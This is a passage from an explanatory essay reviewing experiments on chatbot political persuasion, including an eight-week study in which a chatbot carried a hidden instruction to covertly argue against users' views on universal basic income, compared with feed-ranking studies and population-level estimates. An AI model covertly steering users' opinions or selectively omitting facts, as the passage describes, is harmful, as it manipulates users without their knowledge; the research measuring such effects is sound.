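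Warnings may work better when they are specific. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. Some first read a warning that the model was politically biased, and one version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the reader's opposing party. The paper reports that people who read a warning changed their minds less. A company with a reputation for slanting its chatbot might therefore lose some of its influence, at least over people on the other side politically.

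The autocomplete experiments are closer to everyday use than a debate is, because people see the biased suggestions while they are busy writing. But the researchers chose the topic and asked people to write about it. Someone who uses an assistant to write emails about invoices would see few suggestions about the death penalty.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In the most realistic test so far, people chose their own topics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform with the features of ChatGPT or Claude and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the platform, the researchers divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

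For eight weeks, one group used a version of a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The chatbot was supposed to raise the subject briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their position.

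Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Nine trials on conspiracy theories had an average effect of 0.45. The researchers also treated a survey question about a $1,500 monthly payment as if it were a ballot measure. The open conversation changed the vote by 21 percentage points. The hidden instruction changed it by about one point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

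The two models on the platform were persuasive enough in a separate test, where a single conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. Velez and colleagues also cite *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that Claude Sonnet models tend to persuade people more than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

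The hidden version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never seen it come up, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the subject. The researchers had picked basic income because it relates to jobs, money and automation. Abortion, by comparison, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

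When basic income came up, the sentences that mentioned it had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. The effect may also have worn off quickly. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had talked about a suitable topic in the day before the survey and 0.059 among those who had in the week before. However, these people chose their own topics and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

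Some people noticed that the slanted chatbot was trying to persuade them. Its users rated it about 0.13 points higher on this, on a five-point scale, than users of the ordinary version did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that manipulating users would therefore hurt a company's business. The harm looks small, because people trusted the slanted version as much as the ordinary one and used it about as often, although the researchers were paying them to use it.

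The result is good evidence that a company couldn't swing opinion on one issue by adding a discreet instruction. It's weaker evidence about a company that tries harder, because Velez and colleagues neither trained the model to persuade nor changed its search sources. A bolder instruction would have reached more people, but more of them would have noticed it.

### Comparing the effects

The last column gives each result, where possible, as a share of the scale's full length. A scale from 1 to 5 is four points long, so a shift of half a point is 12.5% of its length.

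| Study | What people got | People compared, and time | Effect | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed off (Facebook, Instagram) | Over 20,000 on each, three months | No detectable change in attitudes | – |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed off (X) | 3,759, seven weeks | No detectable change in attitudes | – |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed on (X) | 1,206, seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations | – |
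| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts (X) | 1,256, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder | 2–2.5% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One persuasive chat | 76,977, about nine minutes | 9.4 points out of 100 | 9% |
| Lin and colleagues | One chat about a US candidate | Over 2,300, about six minutes | 2–3 points out of 100 | 2–3% |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Slanted writing suggestions | 2,582, one writing task | About 0.5 points on a 1–5 scale | 12.5% |
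| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive chat | 1,406, one conversation | 0.49 points on a five-point scale | 12% |
| Velez and colleagues | Hidden instruction | 2,566, eight weeks | 0.05 points on a five-point scale | 1% |

The effects in the table are several times larger for chatbots than for feeds, mostly because researchers ran the experiments differently. In the chat experiments with the largest effects, researchers chose the subject, told the model which side to take and asked people for their opinions within minutes. In the feed experiments, people mostly scrolled as usual, and researchers surveyed them after days or weeks, when some of the effect could have faded.

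The control groups differ as well. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a persuasive conversation with no persuasive conversation. Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that were both full of politics, so their result measures only the difference between those feeds. The studies also measured different outcomes. Warmth towards the other party tends to change slowly, while many people have hardly thought about basic income and can easily change their minds about it.

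The fairest comparison is between the two experiments that lasted about two months and let people keep their usual habits. X's algorithm moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations and the hidden chatbot instruction by 0.034. The plausible ranges overlap, at 0.04 to 0.21 for the feed and 0 to 0.07 for the chatbot, so the feed's effect may not be larger. The experiments also differed in scope, since X's algorithm rearranged everything its users saw and the researchers measured opinions on several subjects, while the chatbot added a sentence or two on a single policy. This evidence gives no reason to think that a chatbot in everyday use changes political opinions more than a feed does.

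### From one person to a whole population

A laboratory effect describes people who received the message. The effect on a population is smaller, because many people never receive it:

population effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

In the eight-week experiment, the hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had been as persuasive as the open conversation, which had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, the whole group would have moved by 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. It moved by 0.034, or about 0.07 for each person reached. So limited reach halved the effect, and the weaker message cut the remainder by about four-fifths.

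The open conversation is a better guide to what happens when users bring up politics themselves. Suppose a state is voting on a basic income, and the company behind the most popular chatbot decides to argue for it whenever a voter asks about the measure. The 21-point effect from the experiment then has to pass through several steps:

| Step | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who ask an AI about the ballot | 21%, as in the AP-NORC poll | 21% of voters |
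| Those who ask this company's chatbot | 57%, ChatGPT's share of visits | 12% of voters |
| Those who don't already support the measure | Half | 6% of voters |
| Change in the vote among them | 21 percentage points | 1.3 points of the total vote |
| What is left a month later | 40% | 0.5 points of the total vote |

The 21-point effect shrinks to about half a point, or 1.3 points if everybody asks just before voting. Even these figures are probably too high, because the poll counted people who only planned to use AI and covered any candidate or issue on the ballot, and because most voters would get a short answer instead of a long argument. The effect would be smaller still in an election between well-known candidates, where opinions move less.

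The result is far below the worst case in Andrea Prat's measure of media power. If the 12% of voters who asked this chatbot all voted as it told them to, the company could overturn a margin of almost 14 points. Every voter who switches from no to yes changes the margin by two votes, so with the persuasion effect above, the company could overturn a margin of about 2.5 points at most, which would still be enough to decide a close election.

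A feed's ranking reaches everyone who uses the platform, because every post they see there has passed through it. If a fifth of adults used X's ranked feed and it shifted each user's opinion by 0.12 standard deviations, the average opinion in the country would shift by 0.024 standard deviations. A chatbot with the hidden instruction would need about 70% of adults as regular users to have the same effect.

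Chatbots' political reach could grow if people start asking them more political questions. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and politics, policy or social issues in about 5.75%, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. People who ask these questions are probably more interested in politics than most, and such people tend to be harder to persuade.

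### What nobody has measured

The longest of these chatbot experiments lasted eight weeks and covered one policy. Nobody has followed people who rely on one assistant for years, for everything from medical advice to the news. Small effects might add up, or each might fade before the next arrives. Velez and colleagues found no sign of a build-up in their weekly surveys, and people whose conversations had the most openings for the subject were no more persuaded than those whose conversations had the fewest. But even the people with the most openings heard the argument fewer than two times on average, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of hearing it every week for ten years. The researchers had planned another survey a month after the experiment but cancelled it because the effect was so small.

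These persuasion experiments also mostly measure whether a chatbot can change an existing opinion. A person who first hears about a trade dispute from a chatbot has no opinion to defend, and may compare later reports with the chatbot's account. Such experiments would miss this effect, and they would also miss a chatbot that never argues but regularly leaves out the same fact. Nor do they cover a general slant across hundreds of subjects, where each answer might have a tiny effect, though auditors would have more chances to spot the pattern.

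No one has tested what happens when an operator changes an assistant's answers for everybody at once. In an experiment, participants' friends and newspapers stay the same and may pull them back towards their old opinions. That pull would be weaker if the friends and journalists all used the same assistant. Feeds raise the same problem, and people who write posts would also notice which posts the new ranking promotes and start to write differently.

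The experiments on X suggest how a long-term study of chatbots could go wrong. If researchers took an assistant away from people who had used it for five years and their opinions stayed the same, the assistant might have had no influence, or its influence might have lasted after they stopped using it. To tell which, researchers would have to start with people who have never used an assistant, and such people are getting harder to find because more than a billion people already use AI.
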